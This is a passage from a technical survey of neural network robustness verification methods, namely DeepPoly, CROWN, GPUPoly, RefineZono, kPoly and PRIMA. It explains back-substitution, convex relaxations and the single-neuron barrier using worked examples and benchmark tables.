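If l > 0, the whole input range lies on the part of the curve that flattens out, so the straight line joining the curve's endpoints over that range lies below it. DeepPoly uses this line as the lower bound. If u ≤ 0, the line joining the endpoints is the upper bound instead. For a sigmoid with an input between 1 and 3, the true value at x = 3 is about 0.95. DeepPoly's lower line also reaches 0.95 there, while DeepZ's reaches only 0.82.

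This refinement applies only when the sign of the input is known, but the measured difference between DeepZ and DeepPoly was large. On a tanh network with 3,010 hidden units, trained on MNIST with PGD, DeepZ proved 1% of the properties at ε = 0.015 and DeepPoly proved 94%. On the sigmoid version at ε = 0.03, DeepZ proved 23% and DeepPoly proved 80%. Much of this difference probably arises because tighter bounds in one layer narrow the input ranges of the next.

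For max pooling, DeepPoly checks whether one input is certain to exceed all the others. If so, the output equals that input. Otherwise, the output's lower bound is the input whose range has the highest lower end, and its upper bound is a constant, the highest upper end of any input's range.

### Back-substitution on the small network

Singh and colleagues introduce DeepPoly with a worked example that begins with the small network used here. Both of its ReLUs have inputs in [−2, 2], so the two possible lower lines give equal areas, and DeepPoly breaks the tie in favour of 0. The analysis stores these bounds:

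| Quantity | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | DeepPoly interval | DeepZ interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| p | 0 | 0.5a + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| q | 0 | 0.5b + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| y | p + q | p + q | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] |

DeepPoly computes the interval for y by back-substitution. To bound a variable from above, it starts with that variable's linear upper bound and replaces every variable in it with a bound in terms of earlier variables. A variable with a positive coefficient gets its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient gets its lower bound. Each replacement never lowers the expression's value, so the result remains a valid upper bound. When only the inputs are left, DeepPoly inserts whichever end of each input's range makes the expression largest. For a lower bound, it starts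 with the variable's linear lower bound and makes the opposite choices.

For the upper bound on y, the steps are

y ≤ p + q

≤ (0.5a + 1) + (0.5b + 1) = 0.5a + 0.5b + 2

= 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2

≤ 3.

The upper bound drops to 3 only at the last substitution, where x₂ cancels. Inserting the intervals of p and q after the first step, or those of a and b after the second, would give 4, the same as interval analysis. The lower bound y ≥ 0 takes one step, since p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

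DeepPoly therefore combines the better bound from each earlier analysis, the lower bound from intervals and the upper bound from DeepZ. It still can't prove that y is at most 2.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a and b both equal 1, so p and q are also 1, but the upper lines allow each of them to be 1.5. Choosing a different lower line would not help, because the calculation of the upper bound doesn't use one.

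The rest of the worked example shows how DeepPoly proves that one class scores higher than another. The network then computes r = ReLU(p − q) and outputs two scores, y + r + 1 and r, whose intervals are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These overlap, so comparing them doesn't show which score is higher. DeepPoly instead adds a variable for the difference between the scores and back-substitutes that. The r cancels, leaving y + 1, which lies in [1, 4], so the first score is always higher. In a classifier with ten classes, DeepPoly does this nine times, once for each other class.

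### What back-substitution costs

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of calculation as a greedy way of solving a linear program. The full problem is to maximise y subject to all the stored inequalities at once. Back-substitution instead picks the worst bound for each neuron without considering the others, which takes much less computation than running an LP solver.

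It is still the most expensive part of the analysis. Suppose the network has n affine layers with N neurons each. Rewriting one neuron's expression in terms of the previous layer means multiplying a row of N coefficients by an N × N matrix, which takes about N² operations. Doing it for a whole layer takes N³. The neurons of layer k need about k such steps to get back to the input, and every hidden layer needs its own intervals before DeepPoly can choose the ReLU lines there. The total is proportional to

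(1 + 2 + … + n)N³, or about n²N³.

Doubling a network's depth multiplies DeepPoly's work by about four, and doubling its width multiplies it by about eight. Interval analysis takes only about nN² operations for a network with n layers of N neurons each.

DeepPoly has two linear bounds per neuron, and which one a later calculation needs depends on the sign of a coefficient that is known only during back-substitution. DeepPoly therefore has to substitute back to the input repeatedly. DeepZ avoids this because one affine form gives both the upper and lower bounds of a neuron.

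Singh and colleagues suggest saving time, with some loss of precision, by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer or carrying it through for only some of the neurons. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, also gives up precision for speed by computing the hidden layers' intervals with interval analysis and using back-substitution only for the output. The amount of computation then grows linearly with depth, as *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) explains.

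### The same bounds in CROWN

Researchers at UCLA, MIT and IBM independently arrived at the same ReLU analysis. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, call it CROWN. It uses the same upper line as DeepPoly, chooses between the lower lines 0 and x by area in the same way, and substitutes layer by layer with the same n²N³ complexity. Salman and colleagues conclude that CROWN and DeepPoly give numerically identical bounds.

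When u = −l, CROWN uses the lower line x and DeepPoly uses 0. The small network meets this condition, and CROWN's rule would give y ≥ a + b = 2x₁, so the lower bound would be −2 instead of 0. The upper bound is 3 with either rule.

The methods also treat smooth activations differently. For a sigmoid on [−2, 2], CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it further right, so it rises from 0.12 to about 0.93. DeepPoly's upper line rises from 0.46 to 0.88. CROWN's line is much tighter on the left and somewhat looser on the right.

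Because Fast-Lin is as precise as DeepZ on ReLU networks, the CROWN experiments also provide a second measurement of how much the freer lower line improves precision. Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which each method could still prove that an image's classification would not change to a randomly chosen wrong class, and averaged it over 100 images. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius rose 21%, from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin on both networks.

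Choosing the line by area is a rule of thumb, since the smallest area at one neuron may not give the best bound at the output. Later verifiers tune the slope of every lower line by gradient ascent, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes, and this became one of the main techniques in the tools that overtook ERAN.

### DeepPoly against DeepZ

On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was more precise and faster than DeepZ. Singh and colleagues used the same test images as for DeepZ and counted only those that the network classified correctly. On an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties at ε = 0.01 and DeepZ proved 46%. On one with 4,106 units, the figures were 79% and 58%. On three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.001, DeepPoly proved 65% against 42% for DeepZ, 53% against 33%, and 84% against 64%, and was up to seven times faster. DeepPoly also left fewer ReLUs unstable.

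The results were less clear on large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab lists them in the ERAN repository:

| Data | Network | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
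| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly took between three and ten times as long as DeepZ. Singh and colleagues attribute this to DeepZ's representation, which makes better use of the sparsity of convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer.

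At ε = 0.2, DeepZ's verification rate was one percentage point higher than DeepPoly's. With at most 100 images, that is about one image, which is too small a difference to show which method is better on average. But DeepZ must have proved at least one property that DeepPoly could not. This contradicts the claim by Singh and colleagues that DeepPoly is always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks. On ConvSmall, a smaller DiffAI-trained MNIST network, DeepZ also proved slightly more properties for ε up to 0.10, but at 0.12 DeepPoly proved 70% and DeepZ 53%.

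A small change to the example shows how DeepZ can win. Add a neuron p′ that also computes ReLU(a), and let the output be p − p′, which is always 0. DeepZ represents the two neurons as

p = 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5ε₃ and p′ = 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5ε₄.

Their difference is 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄, which lies in [−1, 1]. DeepPoly bounds p from above by 0.5a + 1 and p′ from below by 0, so its upper bound on the difference is 0.5a + 1, which can be as large as 2. Its interval is [−2, 2], twice as wide. DeepZ's parallel lines let the dependence on a cancel, and DeepPoly's lines have different slopes, so part of it remains. (A lower line with slope 0.5 would bring DeepPoly's bound down to 1 as well, which is one reason why tuning the slopes helps.)

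DeepZ may also have had an advantage on these networks, since DiffAI uses zonotope transformers during training. DeepPoly's gains were largest for large regions or for networks not trained for verification. To prove as many properties as possible, one could run both analyses and count a property as proved if either succeeds.

### Proving robustness to rotation

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly on rotated images. They took an image of a handwritten 3, let each pixel change by up to 0.001, and then rotated the result by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. Rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so the possible images form a complicated curved set rather than a box.

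They used interval analysis to compute a range for each pixel of the rotated image, and gave the resulting box to DeepPoly. A single box for all the angles was far too loose, even when they computed it by combining 10,000 small slices of the angle range. They then divided the range into 220 half-degree parts. The proof still failed when they computed each part's box in one step, but it succeeded when they cut each part into 300 slices, computed pixel ranges for every slice, and drew one box per part around the results. The proof took about eight minutes, including five and a half in DeepPoly.

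Singh and colleagues believed this was the first proof of robustness to such rotations. The proof covers one image on a network with 610 hidden units.

### GPUPoly

At 400 seconds per image, DeepPoly was too slow for testing thousands of images or for much larger networks. Back-substitution is well suited to a graphics processor (GPU), however, because all the neurons of a layer can go through it at the same time. The operation is a product of two matrices, one holding the current expressions of the neurons and one holding the bounds of the layer that DeepPoly is substituting. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, turned this into GPUPoly, which they presented at a conference in 2021 and released as part of ERAN. (The first author is Christoph Müller, not the Mark Niklas Müller of PRIMA.)

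Ordinary GPU libraries could already multiply the matrices, but existing implementations ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. In a convolutional network, most matrix entries are zeros. GPUPoly works out each neuron's dependence set, the neurons in an earlier layer that can affect it, so that it doesn't have to store or multiply those zeros.

For a neuron in a convolutional layer, this set is a small block. If the block is W neurons wide in one layer, its width in the layer before is

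(W − 1)s + f,

where f is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the distance the filter moves between positions. Starting from a single neuron, a 3 × 3 filter with stride 1 gives a block 3 wide, and a 2 × 2 filter before it gives a block 4 wide. GPUPoly can calculate the size and position of every block from the architecture alone. It packs the coefficients of each block into a small dense matrix, which a GPU handles efficiently. In a residual network, where the signal splits into two branches and joins again, GPUPoly substitutes through each branch separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet.

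GPUPoly also reduces computation by stopping back-substitution early. If a rough interval already shows that a ReLU's input can't change sign, the ReLU rule is exact, and a tighter interval would not improve it. GPUPoly therefore runs a quick interval analysis first and back-substitutes only the neurons whose sign is still undetermined. It recomputes their ranges during back-substitution and drops each neuron as soon as its sign is known. After each ReLU layer, it uses the refined ranges to update the intervals of later layers. The final precision is the same as DeepPoly's.

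Müller and colleagues compared the two on 500 images per network, running GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100 and DeepPoly on a 14-core processor:

| Data | Network | Training | DeepPoly median | GPUPoly median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 × 500 | ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST | ConvBig | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 × 500 | ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms |
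| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvLarge | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms |

The median speedups are roughly 900 to 1,900 times on normally trained networks and 22,000 to 68,000 times on those trained with DiffAI. The DiffAI speedups are larger because DiffAI leaves few ReLUs unstable, so the analysis can usually terminate early. Müller and colleagues report that the minority of DiffAI cases in which early termination fails take orders of magnitude longer.

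The largest networks were residual networks for CIFAR-10, each tested on 1,000 images:

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Classified correctly | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
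| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The main result is in the last row, where a network of nearly a million neurons was verified in 34.5 milliseconds. That speed depends heavily on how the network was trained. The two ResNet18 networks are the same size, but the one trained with PGD took over 20,000 times as long to verify. Serre, Müller and colleagues, in a poster also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, report that skipping back-substitution saves no time on PGD-trained networks. ResNet34 also classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly, so it is of little use as a classifier.

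The PGD-trained networks are much more accurate, but the radius of 1/500 is only about half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The region around a stored image therefore contains no other image that such a file could hold.

*SoK* states that linear relaxations cannot certify nontrivial robustness for networks of more than ten layers, because approximation errors grow with each layer. The ResNet34 result is an exception, since the network has 34 layers and 8/255 is a standard radius. The GPUPoly results for deep networks not trained for verification are consistent with the survey's claim.

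The experiments also show why GPUPoly keeps the computationally intensive intervals in the hidden layers. CROWN-IBP, which replaces them with interval analysis, needed only 0.13 milliseconds per image on the MNIST 6 × 500 network, but it proved none of the 9,844 properties at ε = 8/255, while GPUPoly proved 7,291. CROWN-IBP also proved nothing on the two PGD-trained residual networks. It could nearly match GPUPoly on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. On one such MNIST network with 176,000 neurons, it proved 9,332 properties and GPUPoly proved 9,338.

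For several years, ResNet34 was close to the largest network DeepPoly could analyze in practice. Then, in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on a network of 13.6 million neurons.

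## Linear-program refinement and joint bounds for groups of neurons, 2019

GPUPoly made DeepPoly faster but not more precise, so it would still bound y by 3 in the small network. Two 2019 additions to ERAN use linear and mixed-integer solvers, which makes them slower but more precise. RefineZono uses a solver to tighten the bounds of selected neurons. In kPoly, the solver uses constraints that link several neurons, which are enough to prove that y is at most 2.5.

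### RefineZono

A narrower input interval reduces DeepZ's error at an unstable ReLU, and with it the errors in later layers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, therefore tighten the intervals of a layer before the analysis moves on. For each layer, RefineZono

1. takes an interval for every neuron from DeepZ;
2. asks a solver for the smallest and largest input that selected ReLUs can receive, given constraints that describe the network up to that layer;
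3. applies the DeepZ rule with the new intervals.

In the early layers, the constraints form a mixed-integer linear program, which describes every ReLU exactly. Solving this program takes a lot of computation deeper in the network, so later layers use a linear program that encloses each ReLU in a triangle. The first layer needs no solver because DeepZ's intervals there are already exact.

In the paper's worked example, DeepZ gives one neuron in the second layer a lower bound of −1.5, and the MILP raises it to the true value of −1. Without refinement, the ranges of the two output scores, [1.65, 8.25] and [1.5, 3.6], overlap. Refining the second and third layers raises the first score's lower bound to 3.25 and reduces the second's upper bound to 3, so the class cannot change.

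A MILP solver that runs out of time still returns a valid but looser bound, so RefineZono can limit the time per neuron, to at most one second on the fully connected MNIST networks. Results therefore vary with processor speed, as the SRI Lab warns ERAN's users. RefineZono spends the most time on neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights. This ranking seems to matter little, since Singh and colleagues verified only two fewer images when they reversed it on one network.

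If the refined analysis still fails, RefineZono can pass the whole query to the MILP solver, which makes it a complete verifier. Singh and colleagues tested this on a hard ACAS Xu property. They split the five-dimensional input region into 6,300 parts and proved the property in 227 seconds, over four times faster than the best earlier tool. The SRI Lab later reported 9 seconds for the same property, and an average of 15.5 seconds per network for the "clear of conflict" property. Reluplex had averaged about 9,600 seconds per proof on the latter, using different hardware.

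Good starting bounds also sped up complete verification on a small MNIST network with ε = 0.03. DeepZ alone proved fewer than 40% of the properties, and complete verification raised this to 85%. It took an average of 28 seconds per image with DeepZ's bounds, 35 seconds with bounds from an LP, and 123 seconds with interval bounds.

For larger networks, Singh and colleagues ran RefineZono as an incomplete verifier on the first 100 test images:

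| Data | Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | RefineZono time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 × 100 | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 194 s |
| MNIST | 9 × 100 | 0.02 | 28% | 44% | 59% | 246 s |
| MNIST | 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 826 s |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 748 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 193 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 × 100 | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 765 s |

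RefineZono proved more properties than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks and the same number on the other four. It was much slower than DeepPoly, which took less than a second per image on all the fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, RefineZono refined only the fully connected layers after the convolutional ones, because the convolutional layers contain too many candidate neurons.

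### The triangle relaxation

The LP in RefineZono encloses each unstable ReLU in the triangle that DeepZ and DeepPoly only approximate. The triangle comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. For an input x in [l, u] and an output r, it consists of three inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, and r ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

An LP solver can use all three bounds, whereas DeepPoly has to drop one of the lower bounds. Ehlers also used the LP to minimise and maximise the value of every neuron, drew smaller triangles from the resulting intervals, and suggested repeating the process.

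In the small network, the LP maximises p + q subject to

p ≥ 0, p ≥ a, p ≤ 0.5a + 1,

q ≥ 0, q ≥ b, q ≤ 0.5b + 1,

with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. DeepPoly's bound of 3 used only the two upper lines. The extra lower bounds don't help the solver to improve on it, because x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and p = q = 1.5 satisfy every constraint. The intervals for a and b are exact, and the triangle is the tightest convex shape around each ReLU on its interval. No method that encloses the two ReLUs separately on those intervals can get below 3.

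### The single-neuron barrier

This limit has a large effect on real networks. Salman and colleagues placed the fast verifiers of the time in one framework and showed that the LP over triangles bounds what any of them can achieve on ReLU networks. They also proved that the limit covers verifiers that work with the dual problem, a reformulation of the optimisation in which any trial solution gives a valid bound, because the best dual bound equals the best LP bound.

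They then measured how much precision the fast methods lose by not solving the LP. Their LP-ALL procedure solves two LPs for every hidden neuron to get the best possible intervals, then one for each wrong class. It is far too slow for ordinary use, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

Salman and colleagues compared LP-ALL with a fast greedy method closely related to Fast-Lin, with an exact MILP verifier limited to one hour, and with a PGD attack. The attack gives an upper bound, since no verifier can prove robustness for an image that an attack has broken. The table converts their error rates into the share of MNIST test images:

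| Training | Hidden layers | ε | Greedy proved | LP-ALL proved | MILP proved | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2 × 100 | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| ordinary | 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 2 × 100 | 0.05 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| PGD | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| PGD | 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 32.5% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 88.5% |
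| certified | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

In these tests, solving the LP optimally added at most about ten percentage points to the greedy result and often left a gap of more than 40 points to the upper bound from attacks. Weak attacks that miss real counterexamples can't explain the whole gap, because MILP proved robustness for many images that LP-ALL could not. On the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers at ε = 0.1, MILP proved robustness for 27% of all test images beyond those that LP-ALL could prove. The loss occurs even with a single hidden layer. The hidden intervals in that network are exact, as in the small network, but LP-ALL still proved 29 points less than MILP.

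A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller.

The last row of the table is an exception. That network was trained to minimise the greedy method's error bound, much as DiffAI does with zonotopes, and the gap almost disappeared. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not be a problem for people who can choose how to train their network. It matters most to people who want to verify an existing network.

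Computing the same function with a different network does not always avoid the barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that even for the maximum of two numbers, no finite ReLU network lets the triangle relaxation compute exact bounds. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the maximum, but if both inputs lie in [0, 1], the relaxation allows the ReLU to output 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the upper bound is 1.5 instead of 1.

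Salman and colleagues list several sources of looseness. One is that the relaxation treats the inputs of a layer's ReLUs as a box, which discards the relations between them. kPoly keeps some of these relations.

### How kPoly bounds neurons jointly

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, call their relaxation k-ReLU. kPoly is the verifier that combines it with DeepPoly. It works on one layer at a time:

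1. It divides the layer's unstable ReLUs into groups of k, putting together those with the largest triangles.
2. For each group, it encloses the possible inputs in a polyhedron. DeepPoly supplies an upper bound for every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, leaving out the sum with only zeros. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities.
3. It cuts the polyhedron into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within a piece every ReLU is linear, so kPoly can describe the outputs exactly.
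4. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The hull lies in a space of 2k dimensions, with one dimension for each input and each output.
5. It adds the inequalities that describe the hull to the LP.

This procedure yields the triangle relaxation when k = 1. A larger k gives a strictly tighter result whenever the polyhedron in step 2 is smaller than a box for at least one group.

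The small network has one group, containing the ReLUs that compute p and q. For k = 2, step 2 has eight inequalities. Four restrict a and b to [−2, 2]. The other four bound a + b and a − b, and back-substitution gives these bounds exactly, since a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂. Together they describe the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, the same shape that a zonotope gives for this pair.

The axes cut the diamond into four triangles. Between them, these have only five different corners, and each corner has exact outputs:

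| a | b | p | q | p + q | 1 + (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The convex hull of these five points has five sides. Four of them are the familiar lower bounds p ≥ 0, p ≥ a, q ≥ 0 and q ≥ b. The fifth is new:

p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2.

A linear inequality that holds at every corner of a convex hull holds everywhere inside it, so the last two columns of the table are enough to check this one. Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives p + q ≤ 2 + (a + b)/2, so the joint bound is lower by exactly 1. Substituting a + b = 2x₁ gives

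y = p + q ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2.

This proves that y is at most 2.5, while the true maximum is 2. The bound improves because the diamond excludes the impossible combination a = b = 2.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier without joint bounds. It still encloses one ReLU at a time, but as a function of all the neurons that feed into it instead of their weighted sum alone. In the small network this gives p ≤ 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, q ≤ 1 − x₂, so the sum is again at most 2. Müller and colleagues list results for both this method and kPoly on six networks. This method verified more images than kPoly on four of them and fewer on two.

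Joint bounds do not always help. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has only one ReLU, so kPoly has no other ReLU to group it with and uses the triangle relaxation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) study stronger joint relaxations in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* and prove that even these are incomplete.

### What kPoly verified

Singh and colleagues tested kPoly on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, at radii that they chose to be difficult. The attack upper bounds in the last column come from the SRI Lab's later benchmark list:

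| Data | Network | Training | ε | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | kPoly time | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 × 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 160 | 312 | 441 | 307 s | 842 |
| MNIST | 9 × 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 182 | 304 | 369 | 171 s | 820 |
| MNIST | 6 × 200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 292 | 341 | 574 | 187 s | 901 |
| MNIST | 9 × 200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 259 | 316 | 506 | 464 s | 911 |
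| MNIST | ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 158 | 179 | 347 | 477 s | 746 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 711 | 648 | 736 | 40 s | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | PGD | 2/255 | 359 | 347 | 399 | 86 s | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 421 | 305 | 459 | 346 s | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | certified | 8/255 | 243 | 243 | 245 | 91 s | 253 |

(The fully connected networks have one hidden layer fewer than their names suggest, and Müller and colleagues later renamed them 5 × 100, 8 × 100 and so on.)

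kPoly proved the most properties on every network. On the five networks with ordinary training, it closed between 29% and 46% of the gap between DeepPoly and the attack upper bound. The gains were smaller on the other four, where DeepPoly was already closer to the limit. Singh and colleagues write that kPoly was faster than RefineZono on all the networks, but their own figures show an exception: RefineZono took 27 seconds on ResNet.

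These totals don't isolate the effect of the joint bounds, because on the fully connected networks kPoly also refines the hidden neurons' intervals with an LP and uses a MILP for the second ReLU layer, as RefineZono does. A more direct comparison used 100 images on the MNIST ConvSmall network. kPoly proved 20 properties with triangles alone, taking an average of 9 seconds per image, and 35 with joint bounds. This comparison may still overstate how far kPoly got past the barrier, because the run with triangles took its hidden intervals from DeepPoly and solved an LP only for the final property. LP-ALL, with its optimal intervals, might have proved more than 20.

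Singh and colleagues also measured the volume of the box that contains all ten outputs of the 9 × 200 network for one input region. It was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with groups of two and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. Volume multiplies the improvements in ten dimensions, so the average output range narrowed by much less, about five times with groups of two and about eight times with groups of three.

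### The cost of exact hulls

Larger groups capture more of the links between neurons, but the work per group grows very quickly:

| Group size k | Dimensions of the hull | Inequalities on the inputs | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 26 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 242 | 32 |

The convex hull problem is NP-hard in general. For a shape with v corners in 2k dimensions, the exact algorithm that Müller and colleagues cite takes time proportional to about vᵏ in the worst case, and v rises steeply with k. They report that a standard exact computation takes several minutes for one group of four ReLUs. A verifier has to compute hulls for many groups per layer and repeat the work for every image.

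kPoly therefore computes exact hulls only for groups of two or three. To handle five ReLUs, it takes each of the ten possible triples among them and combines the resulting inequalities, which replaces one hull in ten dimensions with ten hulls in six. The result is looser than the exact hull for five but tighter than using a single triple. On the large convolutional networks, kPoly also uses plain triangles for the first three ReLU layers. On ConvSmall and ResNet, it limits itself to 500 groups of three.

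The number of groups restricts kPoly as much as their size does. Its basic scheme puts each neuron in only one group. If a layer has 100 unstable ReLUs, 33 groups of three cover only 2% of the pairs, and the LP has no joint constraint for the rest. Choosing the groups more cleverly doesn't seem to help much. In the test where kPoly proved 35 properties, it still proved 34 with random groups.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes joint bounds for only a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons, because computing them for all neurons still takes too long. PRIMA instead reduces the computation time for each group by approximating its convex hull, so it can use many more groups and let them overlap.

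## How PRIMA bounds groups of neurons, 2021 to 2022

PRIMA (Precise Multi-neuron Abstraction) follows the same outline as kPoly, but it allows groups of neurons to overlap and does not compute an exact convex hull for every group. Müller and colleagues instead approximate the hulls with two new algorithms, the Split-Bound-Lift Method and the Partial Double Description Method. These need only linear bounds on each part of an activation function's input range, so PRIMA also handles sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, whereas kPoly is limited to ReLUs.

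### Overlapping groups

PRIMA combines many small groups of neurons, usually three per group. Treating a whole layer as one group would give the tightest convex shape, but for 100 neurons this means computing a hull in 200 dimensions. Because the small groups can overlap, their constraints can also link neurons that are not in the same group. For example, if one group contains neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another contains neurons 3, 4 and 5, neuron 1 is linked to neuron 5 through neuron 3.

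PRIMA sorts a layer's unstable neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxations and splits the sorted list into sets of n_s neurons. Within each set, it picks groups of k neurons such that no two groups share more than s neurons. For ReLU networks, Müller and colleagues mostly use k = 3, s = 1 and n_s = 50 or 100, typically large enough to put all of a layer's unstable neurons in one set. For sigmoid and tanh networks, they reduce n_s to 10.

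A set of 100 neurons contains 161,700 possible groups of three. With s = 1, no pair of neurons can appear in two groups. There are 4,950 pairs and each group uses three of them, so PRIMA can choose at most 1,650 groups. If groups could not overlap at all, only 33 would fit. In practice, many neurons are stable and need no group. Verifying one image on the MNIST 5 × 100 network involved about 360 groups across all layers.

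Larger groups and more overlap between them seem to be a poor use of time. On 100 images for the 5 × 100 network, with n_s = 20, raising the overlap s from 1 to 2 increased the average time per image from 6.5 to 68 seconds. Raising the group size k from 3 to 4 instead increased it to 54 seconds. Neither change let PRIMA prove robustness for any more images.

The number of groups matters more than which groups are chosen. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network, Müller and colleagues measured how much the joint constraints improved the bound on the difference between two class scores, compared with triangles alone. A random tenth of PRIMA's groups gave 37% of the full improvement. Replacing all of PRIMA's groups with the same number of random ones reduced the improvement by only about 10%, and using about twice as many random groups restored it. Random selection is less efficient because some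 neurons end up in no group and some groups overlap heavily.

### Octahedra around the inputs

To compute joint constraints for a group of k neurons, PRIMA needs bounds on the combinations of inputs the group can receive. The known constraints on a layer's inputs describe a shape with one dimension per neuron, and projecting this shape exactly onto three of those dimensions takes too much computation. PRIMA therefore encloses the projection as kPoly does, with 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities from DeepPoly or GPUPoly.

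The resulting shape is called an octahedron, after the eight-sided solid |x| + |y| + |z| ≤ 1. The diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2 from the small network is a two-dimensional example.

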